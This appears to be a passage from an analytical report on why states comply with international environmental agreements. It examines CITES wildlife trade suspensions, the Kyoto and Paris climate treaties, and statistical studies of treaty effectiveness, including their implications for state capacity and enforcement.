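In *International environmental agreements and imperfect enforcement*, Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2023) tested whether wildlife recovers after the parties list a species. They used a database of counts for 10,794 populations of 3,385 vertebrate species in 185 countries between 1950 and 2015. A population here means one species in one place, such as Cape vultures in Namibia.

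Heid and Márquez-Ramos compared changes in population over time, because listed species tend to be rarer and more threatened than others, and comparing their numbers alone would make the convention look harmful. If a listed population falls from 100 animals to 90 while unlisted populations fall from 100 to 75, the listed population is 90 ÷ 75 = 1.2 times as large as expected, which counts as a gain of 20% even though its numbers fell. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the listing, and they did move roughly in parallel before 1975.

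The average gain in the real data was also 20%. It took 16 to 20 years to appear, and nearly all of it was in Category 1 countries. Populations there were about 22% larger than expected after 16 to 20 years of listing and 66% larger after more than 20 years. Other member countries showed no reliable gain. Complete trade bans and permit systems did about equally well.

Category 1 status reflects only a country's legislation, though Heid and Márquez-Ramos describe countries in this category as having strong enforcement. By July 2018 the category included Cambodia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as an earlier table from CITES (2018) shows. They also applied a single version of the list to the whole period, so a country whose laws were complete by the date of that list is counted as a strong enforcer even decades before then.

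The gains were also concentrated in countries with high incomes and little corruption. These characteristics correlate so closely with Category 1 (0.74 to 0.99) that the main analysis can't show which of them matters. The Category 1 result held up alongside the others when Heid and Márquez-Ramos left out elephants, sharks, turtles and whales, whose listings are often contentious.

Their estimate for bribery at customs comes closer to measuring policing. It uses the share of people who say that their household paid customs a bribe in the past year:

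gain from listing = −1.281 + 1.7 × (share who paid no bribe)

The estimated gain from listing is about 22% at the sample average, where 12% of households bribed customs, and falls to zero when 25% do. The exact threshold depends on assuming a linear relationship.

Large animals were an exception and gained from listing even in countries outside Category 1. This may be because an untrained officer can recognise an elephant tusk but not a rare frog, so protecting large species takes less capacity. Governments may also try harder to protect famous animals. Kazakhstan was still in Category 2 when Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025) listed the "dramatic recovery" of its saiga antelope among the convention's recent successes.

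The convention's contribution to the average gain is less certain. When Heid and Márquez-Ramos compared listed species only with similar unlisted ones, the average gain shrank and was no longer statistically significant, although the difference between Category 1 and other members remained. Challender, ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues conclude in *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* that the convention is proving ineffective at deterring illegal or unsustainable trade. Both could be right if most of the gains occurred in countries where smuggling was never the main threat.

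### Filing a report and passing a law

The suspensions give a rough idea of what weak administrations can manage. In December 2002 the parties recommended suspending trade with eight states that had not submitted their annual trade reports: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Djibouti, Dominica, Liberia, Rwanda, Somalia and Vanuatu. They withdrew the recommendation for all but Somalia during 2003 (CITES, *Reissue of a recommendation to suspend trade*, 2006), presumably because the other seven had submitted their reports.

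Three of the seven, Djibouti, Liberia and Rwanda, were soon suspended again. They were among eight states that lost commercial wildlife trade in 2004 because they had neither an adequate law nor a plan to pass one, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2004). Their officials could evidently produce a report under pressure, but passing a law also requires drafters, agreement between ministries and time in parliament. In the two-part test, the capacity required (r) had risen while the states' own capacity (k) had hardly changed.

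Ten states came under CITES suspension in 2004 for lacking the required laws, including Mauritania and Somalia, which were added that July. By February 2025, five of the ten were in Category 1 (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania, Panama and Sierra Leone). That is a lower share than among all parties, but these states started further behind, and nobody can tell how many would have passed laws without a suspension.

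Guinea-Bissau and Liberia responded differently to the same pressure. Commercial CITES trade with both countries was suspended again in December 2006, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Suspension of Commercial CITES Trade with Djibouti, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Rwanda* (2006). Both suspensions were lifted on the same day in December 2008, because Guinea-Bissau had submitted a plan for legislation and Liberia had submitted a draft law. Guinea-Bissau followed through and had reached Category 1 by 2018. Liberia was under suspension again in March 2016, and nine years later the legislature had still not passed its amended law.

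Guinea-Bissau shows that a very poor state can pass the required law after a suspension. But the suspension ended when the country had only a plan, so it was already free to trade when it passed the law. Fear of another suspension may have helped, but so may a change in government priorities unrelated to the convention.

Governments can also avoid a suspension by sending a draft law, even if they report no progress afterward. In late 2023 the Standing Committee recommended suspending trade with the Republic of the Congo and Comoros. Both sent drafts, and neither suspension took effect. Congo kept reporting progress and expected to adopt its law in early 2025, but by February 2025 Comoros had reported nothing further for a year.

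Many delays in the official table are the kind the management school would expect. Belize put its bill on hold after a change of government. Libya had a draft but sent no translation. Cabo Verde was strongly committed but needed help with drafting. The secretariat reviews drafts, often several times, and advises governments on how to fix them. Lebanon, however, had sent no update since 2016, which could mean that its office was overworked or that its government didn't care.

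### Cambodia's monkey farms

Cambodia has had Category 1 laws since at least 2018, but there are serious doubts about how it polices its trade in long-tailed macaques, an endangered monkey used in medical research. The species is on Appendix II, and Cambodia exports animals bred on farms. If a farm buys wild-caught monkeys and records them as born on the farm, the export permit will look correct.

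In early 2025 the secretariat recommended suspending this trade. Five of the country's six registered farms had reported births that were "disproportionately high relative to what is considered biologically possible", according to the environmental news site Mongabay (2025). The secretariat also wanted the farms to log births and deaths and to check parentage with genetic tests.

The Standing Committee did not adopt the suspension. Cambodia received a series of recommendations in November 2025. *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the secretariat found little progress almost a year later. The secretariat said it could not "confirm or rule out the occurrence of fraud or corruption". Cambodia's wild macaque populations had plummeted after demand from vaccine developers drove up exports during the COVID-19 pandemic.

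This doesn't prove that trafficking continued, but lack of capacity is not a very convincing excuse. Officials could keep accurate records at six known farms without watching every port and forest path, and a foreign laboratory could run the genetic tests. Corruption or reluctance to disrupt a profitable export seems more likely, although nobody outside the government can easily tell which. If either is the cause, the government failed the second part of the test, willingness, and more training would do little.

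The case also shows how little the legislation review can detect. A small secretariat in Geneva can read a law, but it can't routinely inspect farms or border posts, and permit records don't capture smuggling. No independent measurement tracks wildlife trade the way air samples track CFC-11. The birth figures were unusual because simple biology was enough to make them suspicious.

### Do suspensions fall mostly on weak states?

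Most of the states under suspension in 2004 were poor and African. If the convention punishes governments for lacking lawyers and parliamentary time, it may be treating inability as defiance, which the management school warns against. A suspension also takes away income from legal trade and doesn't train the officials these governments lack.

Defenders of trade suspensions usually argue that they protect wildlife, whatever the reason a country lacks the required law. If a country has no law against smuggling, foreign buyers have little reason to trust its permits. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service justified its restrictions on those grounds in 2008. The procedure is also fairly lenient, since governments get warnings and help and can usually avoid a suspension by sending a serious draft law. The countries targeted are not always poor either. According to CITES, oil-rich Oman was asking the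 Standing Committee to lift a suspension in February 2025.

These points answer the charge of unfairness reasonably well, but they don't show that suspensions work. Djibouti has been suspended since April 2004 and was still in Category 3 more than 20 years later. The loss (s) depends on how much listed wildlife a country sells legally, and a state that sells very little can ignore a suspension almost indefinitely.

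The committee sometimes acts on poor policing. In 2016 it recommended suspending trade with three parties that had failed to carry out plans against ivory trafficking, as tralac, a South African trade law centre, reported. But such cases require a judgement about conduct, which gives other governments more room to protect a supplier. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, repeats a claim that countries buying Cambodian monkeys did most to block the 2025 suspension. The group has an interest in the dispute and the claim is second-hand, but those countries did have an incentive to block it, because they would have had to cut off their own laboratories' supply, whereas importers lose far less by stopping trade with Djibouti.

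## Kyoto and Paris: binding climate targets compared with national pledges

The wildlife convention's trade suspensions fall mostly on poor countries, which remain members. A state that finds a commitment too burdensome can also leave the treaty. Climate change provides the clearest examples, because governments have tried two very different treaties on the same problem. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol and has left the Paris Agreement twice.

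The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels, but none for developing countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each party chooses its own target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years.

| | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a target | Richer countries | Every party |
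| Who sets it | Governments, by negotiation | Each state for itself |
| What the state must do | Meet the target | Submit a target, pursue policies to meet it and report |
| If it misses the target | Makes up the excess plus 30% in the next period | No penalty |
| Notice needed to leave | One year | One year |

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

A party that exceeded its Kyoto limit had to make up the excess, plus another 30%, in the next period. It also had to submit a plan for doing so, and it lost the right to sell emission permits to other countries.

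Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990, has an annual limit of 94 and emits 117 a year. Over five years its excess is (117 − 94) × 5 = 115 units, and the penalty raises the debt to 115 × 1.3 = 149.5. But governments still had to negotiate the next period's limits, and each had to consent to its own. By holding out for a limit 30 units a year looser than it would otherwise have accepted, this country could cancel the whole debt within five years. It could also refuse a new limit, as Japan, Russia and New Zealand did for 2013–2020.

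Canada's limit under the Kyoto Protocol was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but in 2009 it emitted about 17% more than in 1990. A Liberal government had ratified the protocol in 2002, but the Conservatives who took office in 2006 considered the target unattainable. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was withdrawing. Peter Kent, the environment minister, estimated that complying would cost about C$14 billion, mostly for permits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended and almost three years before parties had to hold enough permits to cover their emissions, so Canada never formally missed its target.

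Battaglini and Harstad cite Canada as a country that ratified the Kyoto Protocol and then reneged. Canada's case fits the part of their model in which a penalty is too small to bind a later government that cares less about the environment. It is weaker evidence for their claim that governments choose small penalties to win elections, because dozens of countries negotiated Kyoto's terms.

Lack of capacity explains very little of Canada's failure to comply. Kyoto let a state meet its limit by paying for cuts elsewhere, so Canada could have complied without closing any power stations. Other rich countries paid for such cuts. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that nine of the 36 countries that took part fully, including Japan and Norway, emitted more than their limits but covered the difference with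 permits, so all 36 complied.

That perfect record excludes Canada, which withdrew, and the United States, which signed but never ratified. Easy targets also explain much of it. Together the 36 countries emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed, but about 2.2 billion of that came from the collapse of communist economies after 1990. The selection effect here also arose at the end, because Canada was going to miss its target and withdrew before the failure could be counted.

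### Whether Kyoto cut emissions

Kim (2014), in *Essays on the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, used data on 209 countries to compare similar countries with and without commitments, and found that carbon dioxide emissions fell more in the richer group. The data stop in 2008, the first year the limits applied, so the result mostly reflects what countries did in preparation. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, covers more of the period and estimates that emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the protocol.

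Almer and Winkler (2017) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. They compared the major emitters that had binding targets with synthetic twins, as Isaksen did for the air pollution protocols, and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced their emissions. An average across many countries can hide this because it weights small and large countries equally unless the researcher adjusts for size.

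Cutting a country's domestic emissions may not help the climate if factories move abroad. If domestic emissions fall from 100 units to 93 while emissions from making its imports rise from 20 to 27, the country's consumption causes as much pollution as before. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) tested for this in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Because countries chose whether to accept Kyoto commitments, the study used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which would. Membership reflects a willingness to join treaties but should have no direct effect on emissions. Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by about 7%, but it did not reduce carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points.

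This is a problem of treaty design. Kyoto limited emissions on each country's own territory and set no limits for many of its trading partners, so a country could comply fully while its consumption caused as much pollution as before. But the estimate depends on court membership being a good predictor for this purpose, and countries that joined the court may have differed in other ways, such as having greener voters. The data also end before the limits applied.

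### Filing pledges under Paris

The Paris Agreement requires less of its parties than Kyoto did, but many were late even in submitting a target. New pledges for 2035 were due by 10 February 2025. IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* lists Brazil, Britain, the United States, Switzerland and New Zealand among those on time, along with Lesotho, Zimbabwe and the Marshall Islands. Carbon Brief's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* lists only 13, omitting Botswana and Lesotho. Countries responsible for 83% of the world's emissions missed the deadline, although Canada and Japan were only days late.

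By the end of September 2025, 60 pledges had been submitted or announced, covering 63% of emissions, according to IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large*. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that China, the European Union and Türkiye had announced but not yet submitted theirs. A draft decision from the climate summit in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, counts 163 parties with new pledges (UNFCCC, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*, 2026).

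Weak administration is a poor explanation for most of this delay. Zimbabwe filed on time, while the European Union, which has far more officials, missed the deadline because its members were still arguing about how much to promise. Capacity probably matters more for the reports on emissions and policies due from parties every two years. The first were due at the end of 2024, but some parties had still not submitted theirs when the decision was drafted. The draft encourages them to do so and asks for more support to help developing countries prepare the reports.

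### Weak pledges and weaker policies

Each year, UNEP estimates how much the world would warm under current policies and how much it would warm if governments met their pledges. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports the latest figures, from October 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives the previous year's figures. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, makes similar projections in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

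| Projected warming by 2100 | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| If governments meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to 1.5°C. In the 2026 figures, keeping every pledge would reduce warming by only 0.1–0.2°C, leaving it at least 0.6°C too high. The shortfall therefore comes mostly from how little governments promised, and less from their failure to carry it out. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), full implementation would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, whereas returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century with the least possible overshoot would take a 45% cut. The UN's climate secretariat expects the pledges to cut emissions by just 6% by 2035, Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate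 pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports.

Compliance rates are misleading here because, as the enforcement school argues, countries can comply with weak targets without doing anything extra. UNEP's 2025 assessment put seven G20 members on track for their 2030 targets and nine off track or uncertain, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* (2025). But the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) notes that the countries on track typically have targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce.

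The gap between pledges and policies also narrowed from one UNEP report to the next, because the pledges now add up to less. Current policies lead to the same warming as before, so the narrower gap doesn't show that states are keeping their promises better. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions. Once a state leaves, its pledge no longer counts, so the state can't be recorded as breaking it.

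Paris may still have done some good. The draft summit decision cites some projections from before 2015 of more than 4°C of warming. But clean energy has also become much cheaper since then, and solar power has spread seven times faster than people expected when governments adopted the agreement. Paris may have encouraged some of the investment in clean energy, but nobody can say how much of the improvement in projected warming it caused.

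### The United States leaves again

The United States submitted its 2035 pledge shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump began withdrawing the country from the Paris Agreement almost immediately, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. UNEP estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to the warming expected if countries kept their pledges, and Climate Action Tracker estimated that removing the American targets would add 0.06–0.07°C.

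This was the second American exit. Trump's first administration withdrew in November 2020, and Joe Biden's government rejoined three months later. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the parent climate convention, which the US had joined in 1992. That withdrawal also requires a year's notice, so it could not take effect before January 2027.

The United States left the Paris Agreement even though the treaty let it choose its own target and set no penalty for missing it. This weakens the idea that lenient treaties keep difficult members. Leniency may still have limited the damage, since most other governments later submitted new pledges, including many that had no binding target under Kyoto.

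### Which pledges experts believe

Since Paris relies on voluntary targets, it matters which governments are likely to keep them. For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked more than 800 climate experts to judge how ambitious countries' pledges were and how likely countries were to fulfil them.

The experts generally rated the boldest pledges as the most credible, and they rated Europe's especially highly. This conflicts with the theory that governments promise more when they don't intend to deliver. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in their ratings than anything else, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained almost none of it. If the experts are right, c in the two-part test matters less than a government's ability to make a policy and stick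 to it.

That would favour the capacity explanation, but the survey measures opinions about the future, and experts may assume that well-run countries keep their promises. Many would presumably have expected Norway to meet its nitrogen oxide ceiling, which it missed. Poorer countries also scored well for expected compliance, which a commentary from Tsinghua University interprets as optimism that richer countries would pay for the necessary cuts. If so, those scores partly reflect experts' confidence in the richer countries.

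The survey finished in 2020, during Trump's first term, and Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News (*Is the Paris Agreement Working?*) that the American ratings might be a bit higher under Biden. North American experts were the most pessimistic about their own countries, according to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*.

Later events provide a rough check on the ratings. The doubts about the United States proved justified, and a rating made two years later might have held up less well. But in November 2026 Climate Action Tracker named Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries rolling back climate policy "at a staggering level". Canada and New Zealand have professional civil services and stable democracies, so good institutions don't guarantee that a pledge will survive. They may even speed up a reversal, because a competent administration can also dismantle policy efficiently.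 A proper test would compare every country's 2020 rating with its 2030 emissions.

A related problem is that a promise that suits a government today may not suit it, or its successor, when the promise has to be kept. In *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, Sprinz (2026) identifies this problem as a central theme of research. Most of the governments that set targets for 2035 will be out of office by then.

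### The cost of leaving

The two-part test assumed that a state either complies or risks a penalty. If it can also leave, it is willing to comply only if

c ≤ the smaller of p × s and x

where x is what it would lose by withdrawing. Take Canada's C$14 billion as c, and suppose that the expected penalty was C$20 billion and the loss from leaving C$5 billion (both invented). Canada would leave, and it would still leave if the other parties doubled the penalty. Only raising x above C$14 billion would change its decision.

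Trade limits made leaving the ozone treaty expensive, and port inspections meant that countries had nothing to gain by leaving the tanker rules. The climate treaties have no comparable terms. A government that leaves them loses some reputation and influence, but a country with a large economy can withstand that loss if others need it for trade and security.

The United States and Canada had the officials, money and data to comply, so neither training nor better monitoring would have kept them in. Stricter penalties might have driven them out sooner, and their absence matters more than most states' would because they emit so much. Their exits are an extreme form of the trade-off between how much a treaty demands and how many states join. This makes withdrawal terms especially important in any AI treaty, since a few capable states host most of the leading developers.

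## What statistical studies of many treaties find

Researchers tend to study treaties that became famous as successes or failures, so six cases may be a poor guide to how treaties usually perform. Studies that pool dozens or hundreds of treaties have less of this problem. They provide some evidence that enforcement terms help, but their results on state capacity conflict, and an average over very different treaties can be hard to interpret.

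### The first review across policy fields

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and colleagues published the first systematic review of treaties' effects in every major field. Among 24,096 records, they found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The meta-analysis covered 53 treaties.

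The studies measured very different things, from trade to child labour to emissions. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and another raises trade by 3%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Their Z-statistics are 2 and 3, so the trade treaty scores higher although its effect is much smaller. The Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect shows up in the data, which depends partly on how good the data are.

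Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm.

The review also compared four kinds of treaty terms. Transparency terms require parties to share information, and oversight terms provide for monitoring. Complaint terms let someone rule on grievances, and enforcement terms allow a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement terms were associated with better results.

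Hoffman and colleagues planned their comparisons of policy fields and enforcement terms in advance, in a protocol called *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have searched the data for a striking result. The protocol defined enforcement more broadly, though, and included "naming and shaming".

### What the average can hide

Very few of the treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement terms, according to figures in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

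| Field | Treaties analysed | With enforcement terms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 |

The finding about enforcement therefore rests on comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others. Anything else that set those two apart, such as richer members or cheaper substitutes for a pollutant, could explain why they did better, and many studies of the same two treaties wouldn't rule that out. Two examples are little evidence for Poirier and Hoffman's strong conclusion that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement terms.

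Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement terms. Penalties may still matter in trade, because a country can usually respond to a trading partner's broken promise by raising its own tariffs, whatever the treaty provides for. The enforcement school thinks this kind of decentralised punishment works best, but a study that codes only the written terms would not count it.

The poor result for transparency is also weaker evidence against it than it appears. Transparency terms raise the chance of detection, but 31 of these 33 treaties had no formal penalty, so violators often had little to lose if they were caught. Transparency could have no average effect across these treaties and still matter a great deal where a violator has money, trade or reputation to lose, as China did under the ozone treaty.

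A finding of "no measurable effect" can also reflect poor measurement. Five environmental treaties are a small sample, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied many treaties too little. An average for each treaty also hides differences within it, such as the tanker industry's much better compliance with equipment rules than with discharge limits.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Among studies of social conditions and civil liberties, two of the largest intended effects were for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour.

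Smaller negotiations seemed to produce better treaties, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. But economic organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, had better results than UN agencies, so small negotiations may seem better partly because more of them were about trade.

According to Democracy Without Borders, studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier told Nautilus that negotiations may matter more than later enforcement because they bring officials together and attract public attention.

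Another possible explanation is that the estimate depends on the date from which a study measures change. Suppose a country cuts emissions from 100 units to 80 between signing a treaty and its entry into force, then holds them there. A study that measures from signing finds a 20% fall, while one that measures from entry into force finds none. The estimates for the Helsinki sulphur protocol changed similarly when Isaksen moved the starting date. The result still suggests that if treaties change behaviour, they often do so early.

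### Comparative studies disagree about capacity

Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss led a project in the 1990s that compared how different countries carried out the same environmental agreements, including those on ozone and endangered species. According to SSRC's *National Implementation and Compliance with International Environmental Accords*, the project looked at features of the treaties, such as how precise their duties were, and features of the countries, such as their political culture and economic development. In their 1998 book, they concluded that countries with stronger administrations generally complied better.

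By contrast, Breitmeier, Young and Zürn found in 2006 that neither the management school's approach nor the enforcement school's argument about shallow treaties could explain the pattern of compliance across 23 environmental regimes, meaning treaties and the institutions around them. They divided the regimes into 92 parts and asked experts more than 200 questions about the regimes. Two experts independently rated most of the parts. In 52 of the 80 instances where states met or exceeded the requirements, the experts judged that the regime had been a major cause. If the experts were right, shallow commitments can't account for most of the good compliance.

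Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) analysed the same ratings further in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*. The table gives average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, after accounting for one other factor at a time.

| Feature of the regime or problem | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with improvement in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deep or dense rules | 0.40 | 0.33 |
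| Regime improves knowledge of the problem | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Legally binding rules | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Management approach to violations | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| States' interests conflict | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Problem is poorly understood | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The first row seems to contradict the enforcement school, which expects deeper commitments to be harder to keep. But experts rated how demanding and detailed the rules were, and did not estimate what states would have done without them. Governments may also tighten rules after compliance has been good. The fourth row shows that management and enforcement approaches did about equally well.

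These ratings are a poor test of state capacity because the main compliance measure gives all of a regime's members a single score, which hides any difference between well-run and badly run states. Jacobson and Brown Weiss could see such differences because they compared countries under the same treaty, but they covered far fewer countries.

Another large project, the Oslo-Seattle Project, found that "capacity" strongly improved results, but the term referred to the capacity of the regime, which combined its decision rules, the balance of power among states and the skill of individual leaders. The chance of a major improvement in behaviour was 95% when capacity was high and the problem was fairly easy and well understood, compared with 11% when capacity was low and the problem was poorly understood and set states against one another.

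The two sets of ratings also give different results for the power of the states pushing for action. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes did better when those states were powerful, as the United States was during the tanker negotiations. In the other data, the correlation was slightly negative.

### State capacity and environmental targets

*Autocratic Angels?* (Stepping and Banholzer, 2017) tested whether state capacity helps countries meet a set of environmental targets, using data on about 132 countries from 2000 to 2010. It measured capacity by tax revenue and the quality of the bureaucracy, and scored each country on an index of how close it came to the targets. Higher capacity did not reliably bring countries closer.

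The effect depended on the political system. Democracies whose capacity grew did less environmental harm than autocracies whose capacity grew. Stepping and Banholzer point out that capacity determines whether a state can pursue the policies it favours, but not which policies it favours. This is close to the explanation for Norway's missed air pollution target, and evidence from a much larger group of countries gives it some support.

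A state's capacity or level of democracy doesn't always predict its individual policies. Rwanda, one of the states suspended under the wildlife convention, effectively banned plastic bags in 2008. The European Union, which has far more officials and money, later settled for binding targets to reduce the use of lightweight bags.

Economic development was the best predictor of environmental performance. Performance worsened as poor countries grew richer, then improved once they passed a certain income. The result for capacity is harder to interpret because richer countries usually have better administrations, so a model that includes both may attribute some of the effect of administration to income. The index also covers countries whether or not they had promised to meet its targets, so it is better evidence about environmental policy in general than about compliance.

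### How well international bodies perform

A treaty also depends on the organisation that runs it. *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026) examines six international environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018. It compares ratings of how well they met their own objectives with fine-particle air pollution levels in the countries where they worked.

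Pollution fell slightly when the organisations active in a country improved. Moving from the worst rating to the best lowered predicted pollution by 3%, from about 26.3 to 25.5 units. Most of the models compare each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries that work with good organisations and those that don't. Further tests for selection gave similar results, but they can't rule out that a government became keener on clean air and easier to work with at the same time.

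Organisations that were more independent of governments in practice had better results, and practical independence had a larger estimated effect than formal independence. The European Commission pulled back from enforcement after 2004 even though its formal powers had not changed, which suggests why the distinction matters.

### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

The effects of state capacity and treaty design are hard to separate because governments choose which treaties to sign and what those treaties say. Ideally, researchers would assign the same treaty to strong and weak states, and different treaties to similar states.

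States choose which treaties to join, which can distort results in either direction. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies showing that states are less likely to ratify agreements that would force them to change their behaviour, in fields from trade to security. This makes treaties look more effective than they are, as with the International Monetary Fund's rule on payments. The bias may be the opposite for human rights treaties. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign them for diplomatic credit because breaking them has few consequences. This may be why one study of the Convention Against Torture found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that they were more likely to.

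Selection also hides the effect of capacity. If only well-run states join a demanding treaty, researchers have no weak member states to compare them with. EU law mostly avoids this problem because every member must carry out the same directives. Even so, Angelova, Dannwolf and Koenig (2012) found that reviews of research on EU compliance had reached mixed and sometimes contradictory conclusions.

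Capacity can also shape the text of a treaty. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) models a negotiation over how precise to make an agreement, in which each government knows its own capacity but not that of the others. In the model, precise terms attract more members when most countries are capable. Vaguer terms attract more when most are weak or capacity varies widely, because each country can interpret them in a way it can manage.

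An invented example shows how this can mislead a researcher. Two capable states sign a precise treaty, and each cuts pollution by 30%. In a separate treaty, a capable state and a weak state settle for vague wording. The capable state cuts pollution by 10% and the weak state by 5%. With precise wording, the weak state would still have cut only 5%, but the capable state would have cut 30%.

- Average cut under the first treaty: 30%
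- Average cut under the second treaty as written: (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5%
- Average cut if the second treaty had been precise: (30 + 5) ÷ 2 = 17.5%

The wording would account for 10 points of the 22.5-point gap between the treaties in a statistical model. But the wording was vague because the states' capacities were unequal, so those 10 points could be attributed to either state capacity or treaty design.

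The evidence for the model is mixed. Kassab and Zaki rated the precision of five agreements on ozone and climate and tracked whether countries ratified them between 1980 and 2018. As the model predicts, large differences in capacity made ratification less likely. But vague agreements attracted fewer ratifications, although the model predicts that vagueness sometimes helps. Countries that ratified vaguer agreements also had higher carbon dioxide emissions. The study covered only five agreements, two of them about ozone, so the effect of wording is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between them.

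The third difficulty is that strict terms may keep states out. Bernauer and colleagues tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties and got different results for different terms:

- Specific obligations reduced the number of states that ratified.
- Monitoring and enforcement terms made no significant difference.
- Financial or technical assistance increased ratification substantially.
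- Procedures for settling disputes also increased it.

The first result conflicts with Kassab and Zaki's finding about vagueness, and deserves more weight because it covers over 40 times as many treaties. The second result is encouraging for advocates of stronger enforcement, but it comes only from terms that negotiators had already accepted. If governments refuse to write penalties they would fear, the penalties that do get into treaties will deter few states from joining.

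Some strict terms may even encourage states to join a treaty. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental agreements and found that those with more trade restrictions gained more members and more amendments after they took effect. An Atlantic tuna convention, for example, restricted imports from ships registered in non-member states. The ship owners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and Sierra Leone were among those that joined. Researchers still dispute whether trade restrictions had the same effect in the ozone treaty.

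Counting members also treats every state as equally important. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* weights states by the size of their economies, and gives the UN biodiversity convention a membership score of only 0.714 out of 1 because the United States has not joined. A strict term that attracts ten small states but deters one large one could increase ratifications and still weaken the treaty.

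### The six cases side by side

Individual cases are useful because each holds roughly constant something that varies freely in the large datasets. But a case may be unusual, and other things always change too. The last column below gives the factor that the results tracked most closely, which is not always a proven cause.

| Case | What varied | What stayed roughly fixed | What the outcome followed |
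|---|---|---|---|
| European air pollution | State capacity and how ambitious the targets were | Clear numerical limits, good emissions data and almost no penalties | Ambitious targets went with worse compliance, and so did higher capacity |
| EU environmental law | Officials' efficiency, voting power and local opposition | The laws, the Commission and the Court | Efficient officials went with fewer violations, and voting power with more |
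| Oil from tankers | The type of rule | The governments, companies and period | Owners installed required equipment, but many crews ignored discharge limits |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Aid, pressure and outside evidence of violations | The duty to phase out the chemicals | Russia closed factories when donors paid, and China acted after air measurements exposed illegal production |
| Endangered species | National laws, income and corruption | The permit system and the list of species | Listed populations gained mainly in richer, less corrupt countries with complete laws |
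| Climate change | Binding targets or national pledges | The problem and most of the governments | Political willingness and the low cost of leaving, since capable states withdrew from both treaties |

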